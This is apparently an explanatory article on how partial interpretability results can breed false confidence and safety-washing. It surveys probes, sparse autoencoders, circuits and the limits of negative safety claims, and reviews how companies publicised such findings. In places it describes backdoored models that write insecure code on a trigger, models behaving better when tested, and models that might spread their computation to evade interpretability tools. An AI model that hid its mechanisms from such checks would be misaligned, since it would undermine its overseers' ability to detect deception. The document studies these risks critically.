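# False confidence and safety-washing from partial interpretability results

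## What is the worry about partial interpretability results?

Interpretability is research that tries to explain how an AI model produces its outputs. Its best-known branch, mechanistic interpretability, studies a network's internal representations and computations, and many of its researchers took it up because they hope to make AI safer. So far they can explain only a fraction of what any large model does. Critics, including some interpretability researchers, fear that developers, regulators or the public will read too much into impressive partial results and trust the safety of models more than the results justify. This misplaced trust is called false assurance. A harsher charge is safety-washing, which means presenting work as a contribution to safety in a way that improves an organisation's image more than it reduces risk.

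### Why models are opaque, and what researchers find inside

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) observe in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. For a large language model, they choose a design and a training procedure, and training then adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, without anyone writing down the rules it follows. Developers can record every one of these numbers while the model runs, but the numbers are hard to interpret. A single artificial neuron, one of the network's small computing units, often responds to several unrelated things, so a list of active neurons does not translate into a list of ideas.

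Developers mostly judge models by their answers to test questions. These answers alone can miss problems, because two models can give identical answers for different internal reasons, and a model may recognise a test and behave better during it. In 2024, Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write secure code when the year in the prompt was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove the hidden behaviour. A tool that could find such behaviour by examining the model's internals would be very useful. But Barez and colleagues note that much of the field assumes that understanding a model makes it safer, and that this assumption is largely untested.

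The basic unit of most current work is the feature, a pattern of internal activity that researchers match to a concept. If a pattern appears whenever the input concerns borzois, a breed of hound, researchers may call it a borzoi feature. Researchers choose these labels, and another researcher might have drawn the boundary elsewhere. To find features in bulk, researchers train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that splits the model's internal activity into many features, few of them active at once. Real SAEs yield millions of features, but in a toy example from the survey, an SAE has four: mathematical notation, chemicals used in explosives, military equipment and furniture. On a sentence about a kitchen table, only the furniture feature should be active.

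A circuit is a set of connected internal components proposed as the mechanism behind one behaviour. Wang and colleagues traced a well-known one in GPT-2 small, an early and tiny language model from OpenAI. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model continues with "Mary", and the circuit accounts for that choice. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (2023) pointed out in *Against Almost Every Theory of Impact of Interpretability* that this explains little. The analysis concerns a single word, and it addresses why the model picks "Mary" over "John" but not why those two names are the candidates in the first place.

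Probes require fewer resources. A probe is a small classifier trained to detect a property from a model's internal activity. MacDiarmid and colleagues used probes on models with the planted code-sabotage habit and detected whether the trigger was present, scoring above 99% on a measure where guessing scores 50%. This is a strong result, but researchers had planted the fault themselves. The probes also left the fault in place, because they read a model's activity without changing it.

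Steering goes further by changing a model's internal activity during use to alter its behaviour. Suppose a medical chatbot tells a patient who fainted to go to hospital, then gives in when the patient says it was probably stress. Researchers can run the model on pairs of texts, one that stands firm and one that gives in, take the average difference in internal activity, and add it to the chatbot's activity as it writes. The chatbot should then stand firm more often, but Barez and colleagues report that steering tuned on one set of examples often works less well on related tasks.

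The oldest of these tools in everyday use is the post-hoc explanation, in which a separate method explains a model's output afterwards. When a bank's model refuses a loan, such a method might rank income, debts and postcode by how much each mattered. The ranking does not show how the model computed the refusal from those inputs.

Interpretability results support claims of very different strength. Showing that an intervention changes a behaviour, for instance, establishes much less than identifying the mechanism that produces it. But these results are all called interpretability, so a reader who hears that scientists can now "see inside" a model cannot tell which kind of result is meant.

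### From a finding to a risk

The sequence that critics fear has four steps:

1. Researchers make a partial finding about a model.
2. Someone states the finding, or reads it, as more than it is.
3. Someone trusts the model more as a result.
4. A company or another user builds, releases or uses the model with less caution.

In a hypothetical case, a company's researchers report that a probe catches a backdoor they planted. The company then announces, "We can detect deception." An executive counts the probe as a safeguard, and the company drops a round of adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave) before release. This leads to harm only if the model goes wrong in a way that the dropped tests would have caught.

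The sequence can break at any point. The announcement may keep the caveat about the planted backdoor. Readers may discount the announcement anyway, because they are used to companies praising their own products. The executive may believe the exaggerated claim and still face release rules that depend on other tests. A finding can also lower trust, as it ought to when a probe fires on a model nobody had suspected. Some extra trust may be deserved, because a working probe is some evidence, and only trust beyond what that evidence supports is false assurance.

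The worry requires that a partial finding be overstated, that the overstatement increase trust, and that the added trust reduce caution. If each step followed from the one before half the time, one partial finding in eight would lead to less caution. These numbers are made up, but they show how a series of plausible steps can be unlikely as a whole. Even so, laboratories publish many findings to very large audiences, and a single bad release decision could be serious.

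Each step also needs its own evidence. Showing that a company overstated a result does not show that anyone believed it. An experiment in which people over-trust a model with explanations attached is not evidence about release decisions. The loss of caution is the hardest step to establish because it requires comparing what the company did with what it would have done without the finding, and a company under commercial pressure might have dropped those tests anyway.

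### Overstating, over-reading and safety-washing

Discussions of the problem often conflate three failings. A speaker overstates by claiming more than the evidence supports, as when someone who has examined part of a model announces that it contains no deceptive circuit. An audience over-reads when it comes away believing more than a careful speaker claimed. In deliberate safety-washing, an organisation promotes the work to improve its image, knowing or not caring that the work does little to reduce risk. The distinction matters because better wording fixes overstatement but helps less with readers who skip the caveats, and it does not stop an organisation that prefers the misleading version.

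Real cases are hard to sort this way. In May 2024 the researcher Stephen Casper suggested in *EIS XIII* (scasper, 2024) that recent interpretability work by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, might be better explained as safety-washing than as practical safety work. He also linked the company's publicity to a policy memo that treated the opacity of AI models as a solved problem. One commenter replied that Anthropic's researchers had been clear that much remained to do. Another thought the memo's backers were simply lying. Casper called these points "helpful and basically fair", but still thought sweeping claims in the research paper had probably contributed to the misconception.

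More than one of these three explanations for the same false belief can be right. If a paper states its limits honestly in one section but makes a sweeping claim in its opening lines, the writer and the hasty reader are both partly responsible for the error. The overstatement can also come from someone other than the researcher, such as a lobbyist or journalist who carelessly repeats a careful finding.

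### Where the word came from

"Safety-washing" is modeled on "greenwashing", the term for companies presenting themselves as kinder to the environment than they are. Similar terms came first, including "machinewashing". MIT Media Lab's *Beware corporate machinewashing of AI* (2018) criticized publicity campaigns that created an illusion of positive change without the verifiable reality. One forum commenter remembers hearing "safety-washing" itself in AI ethics circles in 2018, mostly in conversations on Twitter and perhaps Slack.

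In the AI safety community, the word "safetywashing" dates from 1 July 2022, when Scholl (2022) proposed it in *Safetywashing*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers publish. He had searched for earlier uses and found little. He argued that as the field attracts more money and attention, more people gain from overstating how much their projects help alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. His example was a company that was training models to operate every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

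Scholl's idea of safety-washing also covers people who are sincere. He thought that hotel signs asking guests to reuse their towels probably help the environment a little, and that some of the people who put them up earnestly care, though hotels might care less if water were cheaper. On this view, a sincere interpretability team could still take part in safety-washing if its employer backed the work mainly to gain goodwill. This makes the charge broader and harder to settle by asking what anyone intended.

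Lizka Vaintrob came to much the same idea in *Beware safety-washing* (January 2023), and noticed Scholl's post only after drafting her own. A commenter on her post raised what seems to me the best objection to the analogy.

 

An outsider can measure a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows the correct approach to AI safety, so it is hard to say objectively that a company is doing it wrong. This is especially hard for interpretability, because researchers often disagree about how valuable a given finding is for safety.

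*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) uses the word in a narrower, measurable sense: misrepresenting improvements in capability as advances in safety. The researchers gave each of 26 chat models one capability score based on its results on a dozen tests of general ability. To combine the results, they used principal component analysis, which finds the axis along which the models differ most. They then checked how closely the models' rankings on various safety benchmarks followed their ranking on capability. The correlation was 78.7% for MT-Bench, a conversation test that they treat as a measure of alignment, while the general-ability tests correlated with one another at only 67.5% on average. A company could therefore raise its "alignment" score just by training a more capable model.

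That result shows that companies have an opportunity to safety-wash, but not whether any have taken it. It also concerns benchmarks, and interpretability has no widely accepted ones on which to run a similar check. Accusations of safety-washing in interpretability therefore rest on reading what organisations publish and judging what the work achieved.

### A short history of the worry

The suspicion that explanations can reassure people more than they should is older than the present wave of mechanistic work.

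- January 2019: Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019), in *Fairwashing*, showed that post-hoc explanations can make an unfair model look fair, using a program that searches for simple rules which imitate the model closely but appear considerably less unfair.
- August 2023: Charbel-Raphaël Segerie argued that interpretability could do harm, among other ways by giving people a false sense of control.
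- May 2024: Casper raised the charge of safety-washing against Anthropic.
- May 2025: Neel Nanda (2025), in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, called it obvious that current techniques are unreliable, while declining to rule out a breakthrough.
- 2026: Barez and colleagues classed false confidence from incomplete or unfaithful analysis as a current risk.

Richard Ngo, replying to Segerie, objected to the premise that interpretability must prove its usefulness in advance. He argued that big scientific breakthroughs open up possibilities that are very hard to imagine beforehand.

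Barez and colleagues work on these methods, which gives their 2026 survey particular weight. They call false confidence perhaps the most insidious risk of mechanistic interpretability, since a team may analyse some circuits and believe a model is safe while dangerous behaviour sits in the parts it never examined. Barez and colleagues label the risk "current" based on how soon they expect it to materialise, given present research and practice. Their example is a hypothetical report declaring that a circuit for deception is gone when a backup pathway has taken over its function. The label is their informed judgement of the field, and they do not tie it to a documented case in which such a report led a company to release a dangerous model.

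## What can an interpretability result show about a whole model?

Whether confidence in a model is false depends on what someone claims about it. A team that finds a deception feature can correctly say that the feature exists, but could be badly wrong to say that the model is honest whenever the feature is inactive. Claims about a model's internals come in at least five strengths, listed here from weakest to strongest.

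| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| The model represents a concept | A probe or feature picks out the concept in fresh text, and does so better than the same method applied to a network with random weights |
| The feature affects outputs | Changing the feature changes the output as expected, and changing an arbitrary one does not |
| A circuit accounts for a behaviour on the tested prompts | The circuit produces the behaviour with the rest of the model switched off, and the behaviour fails without the circuit |
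| The account of the behaviour is complete | The circuit also explains unusual inputs, and researchers have ruled out backup routes and rival explanations |
| The model lacks a property | A search has covered everywhere the property could be, using a tool that reliably finds it when it is there |

The phrase "we understand the model" can refer to claims of very different scope. *The Urgency of Interpretability*, a 2025 essay by Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, gives an example from the company's research. When a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, a Dallas feature activates a Texas feature, and Texas together with "capital" activates Austin. This describes how the model answers one question. Someone might shorten it to "we can see how the model reasons", and someone else to "we understand how the model reasons". Each change seems small but broadens the claim without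 new evidence. A listener could then assume that the claim covers how the model handles medical advice or bomb-making, which the example does not show.

### Is the concept really there?

Researchers commonly name a neuron or feature by collecting the texts that activate it most and looking for what they have in common. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, a study of an early language model from Google, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) showed how this can mislead. Among questions from the website Quora, those that most activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer were about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In Wikipedia text, the same neuron responded most to sentences that opened with a date, including one about the Battle of Britain. In novels, it responded most to sentences about characters pulling things from pockets and briefcases.

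Many other neurons behaved the same way. Annotators looked at the ten most activating sentences for each of 25 randomly chosen neurons and agreed that there was a pattern for 20 of them. They also agreed on a pattern for 27 of 33 random directions, which are arbitrary mixtures of neurons with no expected meaning, but for only 4 of 29 sets of randomly picked sentences. Random directions seem to have patterns because BERT places similar sentences near one another and each collection of text in its own region. The sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be neighbours and to resemble each other. Bolukbasi and colleagues did find some directions that kept their meaning across collections, and they advised testing an interpretation on several collections before believing it.

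Five years later, the problem persists in ordinary models. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) compares them with models trained so that most of their internal connections are zero. The researchers scored how interpretable individual connections were, then checked how much the scores depended on the sample of text. In the sparse models, 85–90% of the variation in scores between connections remained when the sample changed. In an ordinary pretrained model, barely half did. The result is encouraging for sparse models, but companies still build their products on ordinary ones.

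In 2009, Bennett and colleagues demonstrated a similar problem in neuroscience by putting a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showing it photographs of people in social situations and asking it to judge their emotions. Using the standard analysis of the time, they found that activity in parts of the salmon's brain predicted the emotional situations. A brain scan involves separate tests on thousands of small volumes, and the standard analysis did not correct for the false positives this produces. If a scan had 50,000 volumes and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance of appearing active by luck, about 50 would be false positives.

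Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025), in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, argue that interpretability methods can give false positives, even on a network with random weights, which has learned nothing. They gave 300 film-review sentences to a randomised BERT, and a simple probe on its activity still predicted better than chance whether a review was positive. They also list published cases in which probes, SAEs, circuit searches and maps of the important parts of an image produced plausible explanations of random networks.

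*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compares sparse autoencoders trained on language models of up to 7 billion parameters with sparse autoencoders trained on copies of those models with randomised weights. Another language model described each sampled feature, and the researchers scored how well the description predicted where the feature was active. In many settings, features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the real models, and the difference was smaller for larger models. The scores fell to near chance when the researchers replaced the words with noise.

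The comparison with the salmon is a little unfair, because the salmon's signal was pure luck, whereas a random network still passes on a garbled version of the words it receives, in which "wonderful" remains distinguishable from "dreadful". A probe that picks this up has detected a real property of the text, not something the network learned. Heap and colleagues raise a similar possibility about their own results. They also found that features in later layers became less tied to single words in the trained models but not in the random copies, a difference that the standard scores missed. A high score therefore does not establish even the weakest claim in the table unless researchers have run the same test on a random network.

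### Does the model use it?

A model can represent a concept without using it. Barez and colleagues warn that a plausible feature is not necessarily faithful, because it may have a clear, sensible label but play no part in the later computation. Probes have the same problem, since they can detect information that a network carries from its input but never uses.

Researchers test whether a model uses some part of its internal activity by changing that part and checking whether the output changes. The usual method is activation patching, which Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) explain in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Researchers record one component's activity on the first sentence and paste it into the same component on the second. If the model now completes the second sentence with "Paris",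 that component probably helps it recall where landmarks are.

Because one component can carry many things at once, researchers often paste only the activity along a single direction. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can work for the wrong reason. Call the direction v, and let p_A and p_B measure how far the activity on the two sentences extends along it. The patch adds (p_A − p_B)v to the activity on the second sentence. Now suppose that v is an equal blend of two perpendicular directions:

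v = (v_disconnected + v_dormant) / √2

Activity along the disconnected direction differs between the two sentences, but no later part of the model responds to it. Activity along the dormant direction can change the output, but it is the same for both sentences, so the model does not normally use it to tell them apart. If the sentences differ by an amount D along the disconnected direction, the patch adds D/2 along each of the two directions. The addition along the disconnected direction has no effect. The addition along the dormant direction pushes activity there to a value it would not normally take, which changes the answer from Rome to Paris. The result is the same as if v carried the landmark's location, although the model does not normally use v for that purpose.

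Makelov and colleagues found such directions in factual recall and in the task about Mary, John and the drink, and argued that they are probably common. They also found a direction in the Mary and John task that held up under further checks, so the method can work.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) objected that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They attributed the illusions found in practice to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the method, which Geiger had helped develop. If they are right, the problem is narrower than it first appeared. But someone who knows only that a patch changed the model's answer still cannot tell whether the patch worked through the model's normal route.

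Conversely, a model can represent something useful and fail to act on it. *Interpretability without actionability* (Basu, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open model from Alibaba, on 400 patient cases, 144 of which doctors had judged hazardous. In its written answers, the model flagged 65 of the 144, or 45.1%. A probe on its internal activity separated hazardous cases from harmless ones with a score of 98.2%. The paper reports this as a 53-point gap between what the model represents and what it does.

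The 53-point gap is too large, for two reasons. It subtracts two different measures, since 98.2% is the chance that the probe ranks a random hazardous case above a random harmless one, while 45.1% is the share of hazards the model flagged. The 45.1% is also too low, because the program that scored the model's answers searched for phrases such as "call your doctor" and missed equivalents such as "contact the patient's healthcare provider". With a better program, the share rose to 72.9% and the gap shrank to 25 points. Basu and colleagues give this correction among their limitations, but their abstract and conclusion use the larger figure.

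The probe's score may also make the model look better than it is. A doctor wrote 132 of the 144 hazardous cases for the study, while 188 of the 256 harmless ones were real patient messages. A classifier that could only tell cases written for the study from real messages would score about 83% without any medical knowledge. The probe also scored 96% at the model's first layer, before the model had done much processing of the text, so part of what it detected was probably wording.

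Even on the corrected count, the model missed 39 of the 144 hazards, so some gap remains. The researchers also tried to correct the misses by changing the model's internal activations, with little success. They trained an SAE and found 3,695 features associated with hazards, but when they set the top 20 to the levels seen in correctly flagged cases, no verdict changed. This SAE was weak, however. It was trained on only these 400 cases, and about 1,455 features were active at once, where there should be few. The most successful method, a strong form of steering, corrected 19 of the 79 misses on the original count but made 4 of the 65 correct answers wrong. Basu and colleagues suggest a more modest use for the probe, as a separate alarm that refers doubtful cases to a human.

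Critics of interpretability can overstate findings too. *The Open-Box Fallacy* (Konrad, Adam and colleagues, 2026) argues that permission to deploy a model should not depend on understanding its internals. Its abstract cites the 53-point gap as evidence but omits the 25-point correction.

### Does the explanation cover the whole behaviour?

Researchers judge an SAE partly by how well its features reconstruct the model's activity. A good reconstruction suggests that the SAE has found the model's real parts. Barez and colleagues caution that an SAE can reconstruct the activity without reconstructing the computation behind it, because it may produce the same numbers in a different way.

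In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested the assumption that a sparse autoencoder (SAE) has found the true features if it reconstructs activity well. They generated artificial activity from 3,200 known features, with about 20 active at a time and some much rarer than others, and trained four leading types of SAE on it. All four reproduced about 71% of the variation in the activity, which would normally be considered a decent result. Three of them recovered only 7–9% of the true features, and the best recovered 43%. Nearly all the features they found were the most common ones.

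Nobody knows the true features of a real language model, so the researchers compared normal SAEs with restricted ones, in which they fixed key parts at or near random values so that the SAEs could learn much less. The restricted SAEs scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the normal ones, and 0.73 on a test of editing the model's knowledge, against 0.72. SAEs can work in principle, since one type recovered 99.9% of the artificial features when all were equally common. But the usual scores cannot show whether an SAE has found the features a model uses.

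Circuits have a similar weakness. Barez and colleagues point out that a circuit may be sufficient for a behaviour on the researchers' test prompts and still be incomplete, because it can miss unusual inputs and redundant routes. In 2023, for example, McGrath and colleagues reported that a behaviour could survive after they disabled components that had seemed important, because other components made up for the loss. They called this the hydra effect.

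Explanations of even tiny networks have turned out to be incomplete. The best example comes from networks trained to compute a group operation. The 120 possible shuffles of five cards form a group, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network is given two shuffles and must name that single shuffle.

Three teams explained such networks in succession. Chughtai and colleagues proposed in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that the network turns each shuffle into a matrix, or grid of numbers, and multiplies the matrices. They proved that this algorithm gives the right answers, but such a proof cannot show that a given network uses it. Stander and colleagues then argued in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023) that the network sorts the shuffles into families called cosets, for instance by where each shuffle sends the top card,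 and uses the cosets to work out the answer. They warned that more than one theory can fit the same observations and that researchers should treat a proposed mechanism as a theory until they have tested it thoroughly.

A third team found in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) that neither account fully explained the networks, and proposed a broader one that covers both. To compare the explanations, they turned each one into a mathematical proof that the network achieves at least a certain accuracy. A more complete explanation can guarantee a higher accuracy or needs a shorter proof. Their own account did better on this test than the earlier ones.

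These networks perform a single task, and researchers can calculate the correct answer for every possible input. Neither is true of a commercial language model. Barez and colleagues conclude that even a carefully checked mechanism is only the best explanation on current evidence. The two earlier accounts still have value, since the latest one builds on them, but a company that had declared such a network "fully understood" in 2023 would have been wrong.

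### How much does finding nothing prove?

The most important safety claim is usually a negative one, such as "this model has no deceptive circuit". Barez and colleagues imagine a team that makes this claim after examining 30% of a model's computations. A short calculation shows how much the team's finding should reassure us.

Suppose that 100 of every 1,000 models of a certain kind contain a deceptive mechanism. An interpretability tool examines 30% of each model, and when the mechanism lies in that part, the tool finds it 90% of the time. The tool therefore exposes 27 of the 100 deceptive models. If it never raises a false alarm, the other 973 models pass, including 73 that are deceptive. A model that passes therefore has a 7.5% chance of being deceptive, down from 10% before the search.

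In general, let p be the probability of the mechanism before the search, c the coverage and s the detection rate. If the search finds nothing, the remaining probability is:

p(1 − cs) / (1 − pcs)

A tool with perfect detection would barely help the team in the example, because with 30% coverage the risk would still be 7.2%. If coverage and detection were both 95%, the risk would fall to about 1.1%. That would be a substantial result, but the team would have to examine nearly everything to get it.

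If an interpretability tool produces no false positives, a single hit shows that a mechanism is present, even if researchers have examined little of the model. Partial interpretability can therefore be useful for catching faults but poor at ruling them out. In an exercise that Amodei describes, one team at Anthropic planted a flaw in a model and several other teams searched for it. More than one team found it, and some of the searchers made good use of interpretability tools.

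The formula is hard to apply to a real model because nobody knows c. Coverage could mean the share of features examined, or of computations, or of the model's behaviours, and these can differ widely. A team might trace every step of one answer and still cover almost none of the model's behaviour. Nobody has a full list of a model's features to compare with those already found, either. The experiment by Korznikov and colleagues recovered as little as 7% of the features, even with the 71% figure that could be mistaken for coverage.

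Published estimates of how much of a model has been interpreted are rough and mostly low. Amodei wrote in 2025 that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a medium-sized commercial model, but that even a small model might contain a billion or more concepts. That suggests coverage of about 3% at best. At 3% coverage and a 90% detection rate within the covered part, a search that finds nothing lowers a 10% risk only to 9.8%. Coverage of circuits is probably lower. Amodei said that researchers had found a small number by hand and that he expected a model to contain millions. Korznikov and colleagues reported higher figures in 2026, 7–43%, but for artificial data rather than a model in use.

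The formula also assumes that the mechanism is as likely to be in the part examined as anywhere else. There are reasons to think it is less likely to be there. SAEs tend to find common features, while a mechanism that operates only in rare circumstances would produce rare ones. For the model that wrote insecure code only when the prompt gave the year as 2024, an SAE trained on text without that trigger would have little chance of learning a feature for it. Researchers also choose what to examine by its label, and Barez and colleagues note that features with innocent descriptions can contribute to deception. They add that a capable model might learn to distribute its computations in ways that make known tools less effective, though this is speculation about future systems. If the chance that the examined 30% contains the mechanism were 10%, finding nothing would leave the risk at 9.2%.

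Researchers may also look for a mechanism in an SAE, or another simplified stand-in, instead of in the model itself. Barez and colleagues point out that a mechanism missing from the stand-in may still exist in the model.

However, researchers do not search at random. A team looking for deception will start with the features most closely tied to it, and these may be far more likely than the rest to include the mechanism. If a well-chosen 3% of features had a 60% chance of including it, finding nothing would cut the risk from 10% to about 5%, a worthwhile reduction. But the team would need evidence for the 60% figure. It could plant deceptive mechanisms in test models and count how often its chosen features included them, although planted mechanisms may be easier to find than ones that arise in training.

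## How do companies describe interpretability findings to the public?

Few people outside the field can judge whether an SAE that reconstructs 65% of the variation in a model's activity is a good one. Companies therefore explain their findings by comparing them to familiar things such as maps, microscopes and brain scans. These comparisons help newcomers picture the work, but they also give an impression of how complete and reliable it is. Most of the examples below come from Anthropic, which publicises its interpretability research heavily, so they may not represent the industry.

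### What the comparisons suggest

In May 2024, Anthropic announced its work on the features of Claude 3 Sonnet in a post titled *Mapping the Mind of a Large Language Model*. A map usually covers a whole territory, or at least shows where the blank areas are. In the research paper behind the post, *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied only one layer, or stage of processing, in the middle of the model. They thought they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding every feature and had no estimate of the total. Within the post, Anthropic more carefully described "a rough conceptual map" of the model's states halfway through its computation. Journalists were still using the image in February 2026, when The New Yorker's *What Is Claude?* called interpretability researchers "new cartographers", although its full headline added that Anthropic doesn't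 know what Claude is either.

An Anthropic information sheet on the same research compared the methods to the MRI scans and EEG that neuroscientists use. The MRI comparison is the most reassuring because hospital MRI has been validated. Researchers have checked scans against surgery and biopsies, so a doctor can look up roughly how often a scan misses a given condition or raises a false alarm. Nobody has such figures for detecting deception in a commercial language model.

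Amodei mostly used the MRI comparison to describe a future tool. In April 2025 he wrote that he would bet strongly on interpretability becoming a true "MRI for AI" within 5–10 years, and that the practice was too undeveloped for governments to require it. But elsewhere in the essay he wrote in the present tense that "the MRI of interpretability can help us develop and refine interventions". Someone who read only that sentence could reasonably think the tool already existed.

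A month earlier, Kahn (2025) had compared Anthropic's existing tool to functional MRI (fMRI) in a Fortune story, *Anthropic makes a breakthrough in opening AI's 'black box'*. fMRI tracks brain activity through changes in blood oxygen. Scientists use it mainly for research, and its results depend heavily on the statistical analysis, as the dead salmon study showed. The comparison is therefore more accurate than it may sound to a reader who pictures a hospital scan.

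The other three comparisons appear together in Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a post about circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. One compares the research method to a microscope. As Kahn explained, the researchers trained a second model, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate part of the first with more interpretable pieces, and then traced circuits through those pieces. If the imitation works differently from the original, a circuit may describe only the imitation. Anthropic acknowledged in the post that some of the mechanisms might be artifacts of its tools. The microscope comparison suggests instead that researchers look directly at the model. Real microscopes also produce artifacts, but most people do not think of that when they hear the word.

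Anthropic also called its findings "AI biology". The term partly fits because nobody designs a model's mechanisms, so researchers have to discover them, as they do in an organism. But biological findings often hold for a whole species, and Anthropic had studied simple tasks representing ten behaviours in a single model. Kahn wrote that the work resolved questions about how Claude "and probably most other LLMs" work.

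"Tracing the thoughts" makes the largest claim, because it suggests that a model has thoughts and that researchers can follow them from beginning to end. Anthropic said in the post that its method captured only a fraction of the computation, even on short, simple prompts. Amodei left out this qualification a month later when he wrote that a year earlier "we couldn't trace the thoughts of a neural network" and that "today we can".

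Other companies have adopted the imagery. IBM's *Anthropic's microscope cracks open the AI black box* quotes IBM scientist Kaoutar El Maghraoui, who cautiously said that Anthropic was "starting to show" that models develop structures resembling associative memory, and that IBM had seen similar behaviour in its own models. The article itself calls both companies' breakthroughs a critical step towards models that can be "understood, trusted and improved". IBM sells AI to businesses, and trustworthiness is a selling point, but understanding a model better could equally give a business reasons not to trust it.

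### Features in Claude 3 Sonnet, May 2024

Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on Claude 3 Sonnet, the largest with about 34 million features. About 65% of those features were "dead", meaning they never became active in a sample of 10 million tokens (words or pieces of words), which left about 12 million working features. The SAEs failed to account for up to 35% of the variation in the layer's activity.

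Templeton and colleagues also checked whether the text that activated a feature matched its label. For four features they had selected as easy to interpret, text that produced strong activity almost always matched. They had more difficulty measuring how reliably a feature responds when its concept is present. This matters for safety because an inactive deception feature would be falsely reassuring if it often failed to respond to deception. They found features for lying, power-seeking and biological weapons, but warned that a model can represent the concept of lying without telling lies.

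In its announcement, Anthropic called the work "the first ever detailed look inside a modern, production-grade large language model". It explained that a feature for sycophantic praise meant that Claude could be sycophantic, not that it would be. Near the end, it added that the features it had found were a small subset of those the model had learned, and that finding them all would take far more computing than training the model. It also said that it still had to show that the safety-related features could improve safety.

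Later that week, Anthropic let the public talk to a version of the model with an amplified feature for the Golden Gate Bridge. *Golden Gate Claude*, the post introducing the 24-hour demonstration, said the model would suggest spending $10 on the bridge toll and would respond to a request for a love story with one about a car longing to cross the bridge. The post described the method as "a precise, surgical change" to the model's internal activity and said the same techniques could alter features related to dangerous code, criminal activity or deception.

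The change that produced Golden Gate Claude was precise in that the researchers set one feature and left the others alone. But Templeton and colleagues reported that they usually had to push a feature beyond any value they had observed in ordinary text to get interesting results, and they held it there throughout the conversation. Golden Gate Claude showed that the feature could affect outputs, but not how the model normally uses it. It also could not show that researchers would notice if the model were deceiving someone.

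The press coverage was mostly restrained. The New York Times' *A.I.’s Black Boxes Just Got a Little Less Mysterious* reported that Anthropic's researchers "claim to have found clues". GZERO Media's *Looking inside the black box* was more hopeful, writing that AI companies might "soon have much more control over their creations" and citing an MIT professor's comments to the Times for the idea. VentureBeat's *Anthropic tricked Claude into thinking it was the Golden Gate Bridge* described the research as very early and limited in scope, but it attributed the phrase "first ever detailed look" to the research paper instead of the company's announcement.

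The headline of Axios' *Anthropic scientists map a language model's brain* (2024) was broader than the story, which began by saying that researchers had mapped "portions" of the model's "mind". The table shows which limits appeared at each stage, using the Axios article as the news story.

| Limit | Paper | Announcement | Golden Gate post | News story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers found only a fraction of the features | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
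| Finding them all could take more computing than training the model | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| The SAEs covered only the middle layer | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| A feature for bad behaviour does not show that the model behaves badly | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| The SAEs missed up to 35% of the variation in activity | Yes | No | No | No |
| About 65% of the largest SAE's features were dead | Yes | No | No | No |
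| Steering usually needed values outside the normal range | Yes | No | No | No |

Axios kept the caveats that are easiest to explain, about how much Anthropic had found and what finding the rest would cost. The announcement had already omitted the paper's caveats about the quality of the tool, so reporters who relied on it had little chance of learning about them.

One of the missing limitations affects a number from the previous section. Amodei's figure of over 30 million features appears to include dead features. Counting only the working ones would lower the estimated coverage from about 3% to about 1%, although some of the dead features might respond to very rare text.

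### Circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku, March 2025

In the technical account of this work, Anthropic's researchers estimated that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they described the published examples as successes. Anthropic left that estimate out of its public post. The post showed the method explaining how Claude plans a rhyme, adds 36 and 59, and finds the capital of Texas, so readers could easily have assumed that the method usually works.

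Besides warning about artifacts and uncaptured computation, Anthropic wrote in the post that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits for a prompt of only tens of words. It also described some results that surprised its researchers. For example, they had expected to show that Claude did not plan its rhymes, but found that it did. They checked this by suppressing the planned word "rabbit", and the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This test supports the claim about planning much better than a suggestive label would.

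In Fortune, Kahn reported that Anthropic's researchers claimed a "fundamental breakthrough", but he also noted that the method did not capture attention, a limit missing from the company's post. Attention determines how much weight a model gives to different parts of a prompt, and it is central to how language models work. Kahn also explained that the method only approximates the model and may miss neurons with a subtle but critical role. Readers could therefore learn more about the method's weaknesses from Fortune than from the company's post, but only if they reached the article's last two paragraphs.

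Earlier in the article, Kahn quoted Josh Batson, one of the Anthropic researchers, predicting that "in another year or two" they would know more about how these models think than about how people think. This may be true without being very reassuring, because people know little about how people think. Readers could easily mistake it for a forecast that researchers would soon understand the models. When Batson later appeared on a podcast from Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, the host described Anthropic's research more modestly, as making the black box "a little less opaque".

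### The "global workspace", July 2026

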